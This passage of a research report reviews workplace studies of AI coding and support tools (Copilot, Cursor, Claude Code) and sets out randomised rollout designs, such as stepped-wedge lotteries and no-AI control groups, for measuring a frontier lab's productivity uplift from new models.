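Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages to see how agents performed when they temporarily lost the assistant. During outages, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they first got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. Comparing output with the tool on and off would therefore understate the tool's contribution. The same comparison would overstate it if people forgot how to work unaided.

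The tool used GPT-3, which is many generations old, and it only suggested text to the person handling the conversation. The 15% figure is therefore of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but how the estimates behaved is still informative.

### A lottery for a coding assistant

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to a random subset of their developers. At the time, Copilot suggested completions as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed these experiments. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and the chosen engineers could use the tool before everyone else.

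Across 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues estimate that the tool raised the number of tasks completed by 26.08% among those who used it. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. At that standard error, the smallest gain the combined experiments would usually detect is about 29% (2.8 × 10.3), which is larger than the estimated gain. Cui and colleagues describe each experiment as noisy.

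Low uptake makes the noise worse, because the division that turns the effect of an offer into the effect of use also scales up the standard error. If half of the people offered a tool use it, and nobody else does, the standard error doubles, and the study needs four times as many people for the same precision. Uptake also determines whose gain the study measures. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, so the 26% probably overstates the gain for a typical developer.

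Normal events at the companies disrupted the experiments' timing and samples. In a Korean blog summary, *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, jaeminson dates the Microsoft experiment to September 2022 and Accenture's to July 2023. Microsoft's data began with 1,746 people. Cui and colleagues removed non-developers, 16 people who had switched organisations, and one who had adopted Copilot before the experiment began, leaving 1,521. The blogger jsr6720 notes in *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar* that Accenture abandoned an experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. A lab that holds teams back for three months runs the same risk, because a reorganisation can end the comparison at any time.

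### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used public records to study Cursor, the code editor that most developers chose in METR's first trial. A project can store instructions for Cursor's AI in a configuration file. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and found 806 established projects that had added one between January 2024 and March 2025. They treated the date a project added the file as the date it adopted Cursor. Each project's developers chose when to start, so no company controlled the timing.

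For comparison, He and colleagues picked 1,380 projects that had never added such a file. They matched projects on programming language and recent history, including monthly activity over the previous half-year, so that they compared growing projects with other growing projects. They estimated the effect by imputation.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3% | −6% to +12% |
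| Lines of code added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The early gain in speed did not last. In the first month, commits rose 55%, and lines added were three to five times what they would otherwise have been. In the second month, commits were up 14.5%. After that, neither measure was clearly higher than it would have been without Cursor, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

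The dating method may have created part of the spike. A configuration file can appear only in a month when somebody is working on the project, and people often set up a new tool just before a burst of work. When He and colleagues kept only the months with at least one commit, and then only those with at least ten, the pattern survived but was weaker. They attribute this to busy projects having less room for a large percentage increase, but the pattern could also have weakened because the dating method created part of the spike.

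He and colleagues considered two reasons for the fading. The early burst may have slowed later work by making the code more complex and so harder to change. But by their estimate, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, and it rose by only 42%. They find it more plausible that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output was still higher in months when developers edited the configuration file, a sign that they were still using the tool. This is weak support for that explanation, because developers also tend to edit such files in busy months.

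At least 382 of the 806 projects showed signs that their developers may have used other AI tools, and programmers on the comparison projects could use chatbots without leaving a trace. Because the study doesn't compare Cursor with no AI, its estimates fall somewhere between incremental and total uplift. They also reflect older versions of Cursor, which made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period.

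### A company that asked developers to double their output

A later study found the opposite pattern over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and developers chose when to start. Most started with Claude Code after the announcement, though some had already taken up Cursor.

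The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared 451 developers who adopted AI with those who had not yet adopted it and with 113 who never did. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so the analysis relied on changes in each developer's own output. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

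| Method | Estimated average gain | 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---:|---|
| Regression with a single shift after the announcement | 42% | Yes |
| The same, without developers who never adopted | 45% | Yes |
| Regression with a separate effect for each month | 22% | Yes |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18% | No |
| Imputation | 14% | No |

The gain also appeared to grow with experience. Output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after adoption and 1.99 times after nine. But that calculation adjusts for the announcement with a single shift, so any unrelated rise in everyone's output in early 2026 would look like a benefit of long experience with AI. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which includes a separate effect for each month, is a gain of 1.46 times for someone with the usage typical of April 2026.

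They argue that the last two methods in the table understate the gain by treating the steep rise in output in early 2026 as a calendar effect. That is correct if AI also caused the rise among the comparison developers. There is some evidence that it did, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-adopters had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. But if something else raised everyone's output, the smaller estimates are better. By the end of the study the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, so there can't have been many developers left who worked without it and could serve as a comparison.

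Spillover may push the estimate the other way. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. Developers without AI also had to review their colleagues' extra code, which could make adopters look more productive by comparison. He and colleagues count the changes in code review as part of AI's total effect. That is sensible for the company as a whole, but their comparison still needs a group whose work those changes didn't affect.

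The outcome was also the company's target, so people had a reason to inflate it. They don't seem to have done so by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the outcome. Neither check shows whether the added code was worth writing. The company's spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

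He and colleagues could not measure the effect of each new model, which would have been the most relevant result for an AI lab. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and the researchers tried to estimate each one's effect from its release date. The estimates were a loss of 12% for Sonnet 4.5, a further loss of 19% for Opus 4.5, and then a gain of 85% for Opus 4.6. But the same method also showed a loss of 21% for an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, because it was picking up company-wide trends. The logs did not record which model each person used, and He and colleagues doubt that such records would have solved the problem, because people were using the tools more over the same period that they adopted each model.

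### Staggered and randomised estimates side by side

Ideally, researchers would estimate a tool's effect on the same workers and the same outcome twice, once with access assigned at random and once with access scheduled by managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues came close. Before the main rollout, the software company ran a pilot with about 50 agents and gave the tool to roughly half of them at random. The results were similar to those of the full rollout. But the researchers had no data identifying the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the chosen agents with everyone else who lacked the tool, which weakens the evidence that the two methods agree.

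Other comparisons require combining results from different studies. He and colleagues review earlier work on GitHub Copilot, including a difference-in-differences study that found about 18% more new releases of Python packages, with R packages as the comparison group. Another analysis of Copilot's records found that projects accepted 6.5% more pull requests.

| Tool | Random assignment | Observational comparison |
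|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, early versions | 26% more tasks completed (6% to 46%) | 18% more package releases; 6.5% more accepted pull requests |
| Cursor, 2024–2025 | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39%) | 3% more commits (−6% to +12%); 29% more lines added (4% to 58%) |

For Copilot, the two observational estimates are lower than the randomised one, but both fall inside its interval, so the lottery doesn't rule out either. The estimates also measure different things. If an assistant helps individuals write code but they still have to wait for one another, a project will gain less than its developers do, so the differing results can both be right.

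The two Cursor results are based on different outcomes, which could explain the whole gap between METR's slowdown and the other study's increase in lines, without any error in the staggered design. In METR's trial, changes made with AI contained about 1.8 times as many lines as those made without it, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain from a tool that was slowing people down. The projects also differed in size, since METR's were large and the median project in the other study had three contributors.

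None of these pairs shows that a staggered comparison recovers what a lottery would have found.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

One paper seemed to combine both designs in a research laboratory. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a company that had supposedly given its scientists access to an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper described a company with more than 1,000 researchers and claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

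Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are acknowledged in a footnote, came to doubt it and took their concerns to MIT. In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* said that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. MIT asked for the paper to be marked as withdrawn and said that its author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy law, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong. The paper's estimates should not count as evidence.

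Randomizing the order in which teams get access keeps a manager's favouritism from biasing the study, but it doesn't prevent bad data. The tests for parallel trends and for the influence of a single team use a table of access dates and outputs, and a false table can pass all of them. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to check the table against the access logs and the raw records of each team's work.

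The other workplace studies vary in how far they allow this. He and colleagues built the Cursor study on public projects and released the materials needed to repeat it. They also published their code for the study of the mandate, but the data are proprietary and the company is anonymous. Cui and colleagues could name only two of their three companies. They registered their experiments in the AEA RCT Registry, as *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, in October 2024, a month after the date on their working paper, so the registration can't prove that they chose their outcomes in advance. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

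A frontier lab is unlikely to publish its access logs, but it could let an outside auditor take them directly from the system that grants access, along with the code and experiment records, and recalculate the main estimate. The auditor should also ask a few randomly chosen teams when they got the model. A spreadsheet prepared by the people who ran the study is not enough, because it could contain the errors the audit is meant to find.

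### What carries over to a frontier lab

These estimates are a poor basis for predicting a lab's uplift because they mostly come from older tools and from routine work with quick results. A support conversation lasted about 40 minutes on average, so an agent's productivity could be measured within days, while it can take months to find out whether a research idea works. The support agents also worked alone and took whichever customer came next, which made spillover much less likely than in a lab.

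AI labs also have fewer workers to study. If a lab with 500 researchers ran Cui and colleagues' experiment with the same noise and uptake, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would be about 90%. Uptake would probably be higher in a lab, which would help, but most labs would be trying to measure the smaller gain from one model to the next.

The evidence is also mixed on whether experienced researchers would gain less. The best support agents gained less than their colleagues, but junior and senior engineers at the company with the mandate gained similar amounts. The age of the code mattered more. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. A lab should therefore record what each team is working on, as well as how senior its members are.

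The warning about short studies does apply to AI labs. A one-month comparison would have measured Cursor's temporary surge and overstated its lasting effect. At the company with the mandate, it would have measured only the first jump of about 12% and missed any later growth. A lab that can hold back its late teams for only a few weeks won't know whether its result overstates or understates the lasting effect.

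A lab that staggers access to a new model has a comparison group on the old one, as long as the teams that get access later keep using the old model until then. This is one advantage over the company with the mandate, where everyone could move to each new Claude model as it arrived.

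## Randomising the order of access

If a lab already plans to make some teams wait for a new model, it can choose those teams by lottery. The rollout then becomes an experiment in which the late teams keep the previous model and serve as a randomly chosen control group. This prevents managers from biasing the result by giving the model first to the teams they think would benefit.

### Drawing the lots

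Suppose a lab has 26 teams of ten researchers and plans to give a new model to some teams first. It leaves six teams out of the draw. Three work in environments that the security staff have not yet approved for the model, one has to test the model for safety, and two helped to build it. The lab then draws lots among the other 20 to decide which get access first.

Security and safety decisions have to come before the draw, because a team that can't use the model safely should never get it through a lottery. If managers could remove teams afterwards, they might also remove teams whose place in the order they disliked. A team that urgently needs the model should get it before the draw and stay out of the study. The result then applies only to the 20 teams that took part.

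Next, the lab sorts the 20 teams by type of work and draws lots separately within each type, which statisticians call stratifying. If eight teams mostly write code, six run training experiments and six analyse finished models, the lab picks four, three and three to get the model early. A single draw from all 20 would put at least six of the eight coding teams in the same group about 17% of the time, and a difference between coding and other work could then look like an effect of the model. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stratify by people's earlier experience with AI, but with 20 teams the lab can stratify by only one or two characteristics.

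The lab sets the access dates before the draw too, and tells each team its date only a few days ahead, so that teams have little time to save up work. It also writes down the main outcome, the weeks it will compare and the method of analysis. Each group should keep the same model version and agent tools until the comparison ends.

During the study, the lab logs who uses which model and what code or results pass from early teams to late ones. Some people on late teams will still borrow a colleague's access. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to uncover this by offering an amnesty after the study to people who admit breaking the rules.

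Someone outside the company, such as a university statistician or an auditor, should use the written plan and the names of the eligible teams to draw the order. This person should keep the list and release each date to the access system when it is due. Managers then can't redraw the order until they like the result, and the outsider can later compare the list with the access logs.

The lottery can reduce the lab's output, because a manager might have put the model where it helps most. In the earlier example, five coding teams gained 40% from a new model and 15 other teams gained 10%. If the lab can serve only five teams at first, choosing the coding teams adds as much output as two extra teams would. Choosing five teams at random adds the output of 0.875 extra teams on average. Over four weeks, the lottery therefore loses the lab an average of 4.5 team-weeks of output, or 45 researcher-weeks.

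The lab can recover part of this loss by giving some teams better odds of early access. If it gives three of the five places to coding teams and two to the others, the average gain is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1, or 1.4 teams. The comparison remains fair as long as chance decides which teams of each type go first and the analyst compares teams only with others of the same type.

### Stepped-wedge trials

Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* defines it as one in which clusters, such as hospitals or districts, switch to a new treatment one after another in random order until all of them have it. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, reviewed 12 such studies and study plans. They consider the design particularly relevant when a treatment is expected to do more good than harm, or when it can't be delivered everywhere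 at once. Both are often true of a new model in a lab.

*Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) describes a trial in Washington State in which people with chlamydia or gonorrhoea received drugs or vouchers to pass on to their sexual partners. An earlier trial had shown that this reduced reinfection in individual patients, and county health commissioners had agreed to adopt it everywhere. The 24 health districts were to start in four groups of six, with six months between groups and the order set by lottery. The lottery let researchers measure how much the treatment reduced infection in the whole population.

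*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who already believe a treatment works can't ethically delay it just to measure its effect. However, it also argues that if a phased rollout is inevitable, the stepped wedge design is valid and better than most evaluations without randomisation. A lab that delays a model has less reason to worry about harming the people who wait, but it still has to justify any delay beyond what it had planned.

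Even with a random order, the analyst has to adjust for changes over time. In an invented example, 20 teams each complete 20 experiments in month 1, 21 in month 2, 22 in month 3, and so on. Five teams get the new model in month 2, and five more get it in each of the next three months, but it has no effect on how many experiments they complete.

| Access from | Monthly average before access | Monthly average after access | Apparent gain |
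|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month 2 | 20 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Month 3 | 20.5 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Month 4 | 21 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Month 5 | 21.5 | 24 | 2.5 |

When each group is compared before and after it gets the new model, every group appears to gain 2.5 experiments a month from a useless model. The lottery can't prevent this, because every team still uses the old model first. Comparing teams with and without the new model in the same month correctly shows no gain. Researchers don't always adjust for changes over time. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found ten completed analyses published between 2010 and 2014. One ignored time trends, and only six reported how the outcome had changed over time.

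Hussey and Hughes adjust for time with this model:

output = average + team difference + period effect + θ × access

Here θ is the effect of the treatment. The equation has the same form as the two-way regression that returned zero in the earlier three-month example, except that it treats the differences between teams as random draws. In its basic form, it also assumes that the effect is the same however long a team has had the treatment. Randomising the order doesn't remove that problem, because if both teams in the three-month example respond to the model in the same way, the two-way regression returns zero whichever team goes first. So a lab should still compare teams that have the model with only those teams that are waiting for it.

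Hussey and Hughes also found that starting several clusters at once reduced the chance of detecting an effect, mainly because the trials then measured the outcome fewer times. With the same number of measurements, the loss was small. A lab that records output every week can therefore use two or three waves instead of giving each team its own start date.

Slow learning is a bigger problem because it shrinks the measured effect. Hussey and Hughes give the example of a treatment that has 50% of its full effect in the first period, 80% in the second and 100% in the third. If a lab compares two groups over those three periods, the average effect is 77% of the full one, so the lab needs about 1.7 times as many teams to detect it. Hussey and Hughes recommend making each period long enough for the full effect to appear within it. A lab could write up its rollout using the reporting guideline for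 stepped-wedge trials by Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2018).

### Using earlier output more efficiently

When chance decides the order, a lab can get a more precise estimate than difference-in-differences provides. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, start from the simplest case, with one period before access and one after:

estimate = gap after access − β × gap before access

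Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole gap between the two groups before access (β = 1), and a simple comparison after access subtracts none of it (β = 0). With random timing, the gap before access is zero on average, so any fixed β gives the right answer on average. The best β leaves the least noise, and it depends on how well a team's earlier output predicts its later output.

In the report's first invented table, early teams were ahead by 4 experiments in February and by 8 in March. Suppose a lottery had chosen the early teams, so their February lead was luck, and suppose about half of such a lead usually lasts until the next month. Then the best β is 0.5.

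| β | Estimated gain | Implied uplift |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.18 |

If output varies equally in both months, setting β to 0.5 rather than 0 or 1 reduces the variance of the estimate by a quarter, as much as having a third more teams would. But an analyst who chose β after seeing the results could report any gain from 18% to 44%, so the written plan has to include the method for calculating β.

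Roth and Sant'Anna extend this to rollouts with many dates and apply it to a training programme that Chicago police officers received in random order. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Their analysis ruled out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, while the earlier analysis could rule out only a fall of more than 33%.

A lab shouldn't expect so large an improvement, because it has far fewer teams than Chicago has police officers and the method has to estimate β from the data. In simulations with two periods, the method was never more than 2% less precise than the simpler ones, but even the smallest simulation had 25 units in each group. A lab with ten teams in each group should probably adjust for a single average of earlier output. A lab whose managers chose the order should not use the method, because it assumes random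 timing, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends.

Random timing also makes the permutation test valid. The analyst has to shuffle teams within each type of work, as the lottery did. With groups of eight, six and six teams, there are 70 × 20 × 20, or 28,000, arrangements, which is more than enough for the test.

### What the lottery repairs

Randomising the order of access removes the bias from how teams are selected. In the earlier example of a useless model, early teams were growing by 8% a month and late teams by 5%, which created a false gain of about 6% in two months. Suppose instead that ten of 20 teams grow at each rate and a lottery picks which ten get access early. The false gain is then zero on average. In a single draw it is typically about 1% in either direction, which a correct confidence interval allows for.

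The study still measures only incremental uplift, and only while some teams are waiting. Late teams can benefit from early teams' tools or lose computing power to them. A lottery among single teams may increase this spillover, because it often gives closely collaborating teams access at different times, whereas a manager might have given the model to a whole division at once. Drawing lots among groups of teams that share code would limit the spillover.

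### Other ways to randomise

A lab that doesn't want to delay anyone's access can open the model to everyone and invite a random selection of teams to a short session on how to use it. Suppose 70% of people on invited teams then use the model, compared with 40% on the others. Because the invitation raises use by only 30 percentage points, the lab would need about 11 times as many teams to get the same precision as a lottery for access with full compliance. The session also must not teach skills that would help people using the old model.

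Swapping models between teams halves the standard error for the same number of teams and months, a reduction that would otherwise take four times as many teams. Half of the teams use the new model for a month and then go back to the old one, while the other half do the reverse. This compares each team with itself and cancels out any change that affects all teams.

The weakness of having teams swap models is that the new model's effects can outlast access to it. Suppose the new model raises output from 100 to 115, and a team that goes back to the old one still produces 105 because it has kept the new model's code and learned from it. Teams that had the new model first show a difference of 10, and teams that had it second show 15. The average is 12.5, which is below the true effect of 15. Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first one wears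 off. Waiting won't remove useful code, though, and people may resent giving up a better model.

Randomising by task gives the most data. Researchers list their tasks in advance, and a lottery decides whether they use the new or the old model for each one. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have less reason to hold back tasks than they did in METR's experiments. METR's first trial covered 246 tasks, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 in logs. With the same noise, about 600 tasks, or three from each of 200 researchers, would be enough to detect a 15% gain.

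This design can't measure whether a model changes which ideas people pursue, because they choose their tasks before they know which model they will use. It can also miss differences in quality. Some developers told METR that they wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they could use AI.

The table compares the designs for a lab with 20 teams of ten, again using a standard deviation of 0.30 for the change in a team's log output.

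| Design | What the lottery decides | Minimum detectable gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Staggered access | Which teams go first | 46% | Late teams have to wait |
| Invitations | Which teams get an invitation | About 250% | Many people ignore the invitation |
| Swapping | Which model each team uses first | 21% | Effects last after the swap |
| By task | Which model to use for each of 600 tasks | 15% | Covers only tasks that people can define in advance |

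For a typical update, randomising by task is the only one of these designs with much chance of detecting the gain. A lab could combine it with staggered access, comparing tasks to measure speed on defined work and comparing teams to check whether research as a whole changes.

### Adding a small group without AI

None of these designs measures how much AI helps compared with having no AI. A lab can measure this by adding a small group that works without AI for a few weeks. For example, it might find that output is 0.5 with no AI, 1 with the old model and 1.15 with the new one.

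incremental uplift: 1.15 ÷ 1 = 1.15

total uplift of the old model: 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

total uplift of the new model: 1.15 ÷ 0.5 = 2.3

The figure of 2 replaces all the missing measurements for the steps up to the old model. It measures how much AI helps people as they work now, which may differ from the gain since before the lab had AI.

To form the group, the lab asks for volunteers from the early teams. If 40 people agree, the lab picks ten by lottery to work without AI for four weeks while the other 30 keep the new model. The analyst compares these ten only with the 30, because people who refused may gain more from AI than people who agreed. The analyst also has to exclude the ten from their teams' output in the staggered comparison, or the early teams will look slower than they are. METR has considered giving people fixed tasks instead of letting them choose their own, which would stop them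 from holding back the tasks that AI does best.

### What each comparison costs

The costs below are in researcher-weeks, where one researcher-week is what a researcher produces in a week with the old model.

delaying the new model for 100 researchers by four weeks: 100 × 4 × (1.15 − 1) = 60

ten researchers without AI for four weeks: 10 × 4 × (1.15 − 0.5) = 26

The group without AI loses less than half as much output in total, although each person in it loses far more. Even if all ten people in the group produced nothing for four weeks, the total loss would be 46.

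It also gives a clearer result, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from noise. In logs, the gain from the old model to the new one is 0.14, and the gain from no AI to the new model is 0.83, about six times as large. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so at the same level of noise, detecting the smaller gain requires about 35 times as many people.

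With ten early and ten late teams, the staggered study would detect the 15% gain only about 18% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take around 144 teams, and delaying half of them for four weeks would lose about 430 researcher-weeks. If the change in one researcher's log output has a standard deviation of 0.50, which is consistent with the figure of 0.30 for a team of ten, the study of 40 volunteers would almost always detect the effect of AI. A typical estimate would be 2.3, with an interval from about 1.6 to 3.3.

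The comparison of lost researcher-weeks depends on what the lab would have done anyway and on the size of the update. If the late teams had to wait because the lab was short of computing power, the study did not cause the loss of the 60 researcher-weeks. If the update gave a gain of 5%, the delay would lose the lab 20 researcher-weeks and the group without AI would lose it 22. The two studies also measure different things, so a lab deciding whether to end a delay would still need the staggered one.

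The case for including a group without AI is weaker if some researchers refuse to join it. Suppose half of the researchers agree to take part, and their output without AI would be 0.6, while the output of those who refuse would be 0.4. The study would find a total uplift of 1.15/0.6, or 1.92, instead of 2.3. One developer told METR that working without AI felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If a researcher resigned over the experiment and the lab lost six months of that person's work, the total loss of work would rise from 26 researcher-weeks to about 56.

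Lost skill makes the result harder to interpret. People who haven't written code by hand for a year might produce 0.3 in the first week without AI, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 as they get back into practice. The average is 0.5, but the estimated uplift falls from 3.8 in the first week to 1.6 in the fourth. The first-week figure shows what a sudden loss of AI would do to the lab, and the fourth-week figure is closer to the lasting effect. A longer study would show where output settles, but it would cost more, and more people would be likely to drop out.

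The study also misses work that agents do independently of any particular researcher. Suppose such agents add 0.3 to the lab's output for each researcher. They keep running when ten people give up AI, so the study still finds a total uplift of 2.3. The true figure for the lab is (1.15 + 0.3)/0.5, or 2.9. The ten may also benefit from code that these agents maintain, which would lower the measured uplift further. To include this work, a lab would have to switch off the agents for a whole division, which would lose far more than 26 researcher-weeks of work. As agents do more of the research alone, a study that takes AI away from a small group will measure less of what AI contributes.

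### What Chan and colleagues recommend

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They consider staff surveys and tests of AI systems the most straightforward ways to do this. Trials could also answer the question, but would require "significantly more effort". The trials they have in mind would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. The third group would measure what agents can do by themselves, which a comparison between researchers leaves out.

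Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible. Much of the expense comes from recruiting skilled people and designing rules for how they work with the AI. A lab that studies its own staff during a planned rollout avoids some of this expense, but none of the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose compares teams that get a model early with teams that get it late. They also warn that results from trials at different times may be hard to compare because the participants differ. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data under standard rules.

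A staggered rollout could address their question about safety research if the lab drew lots separately for safety teams and capabilities teams. But the lab would need many teams. With ten of each, it could reliably detect a difference only if the new model's uplift for one kind of research was at least about 2.1 times its uplift for the other.
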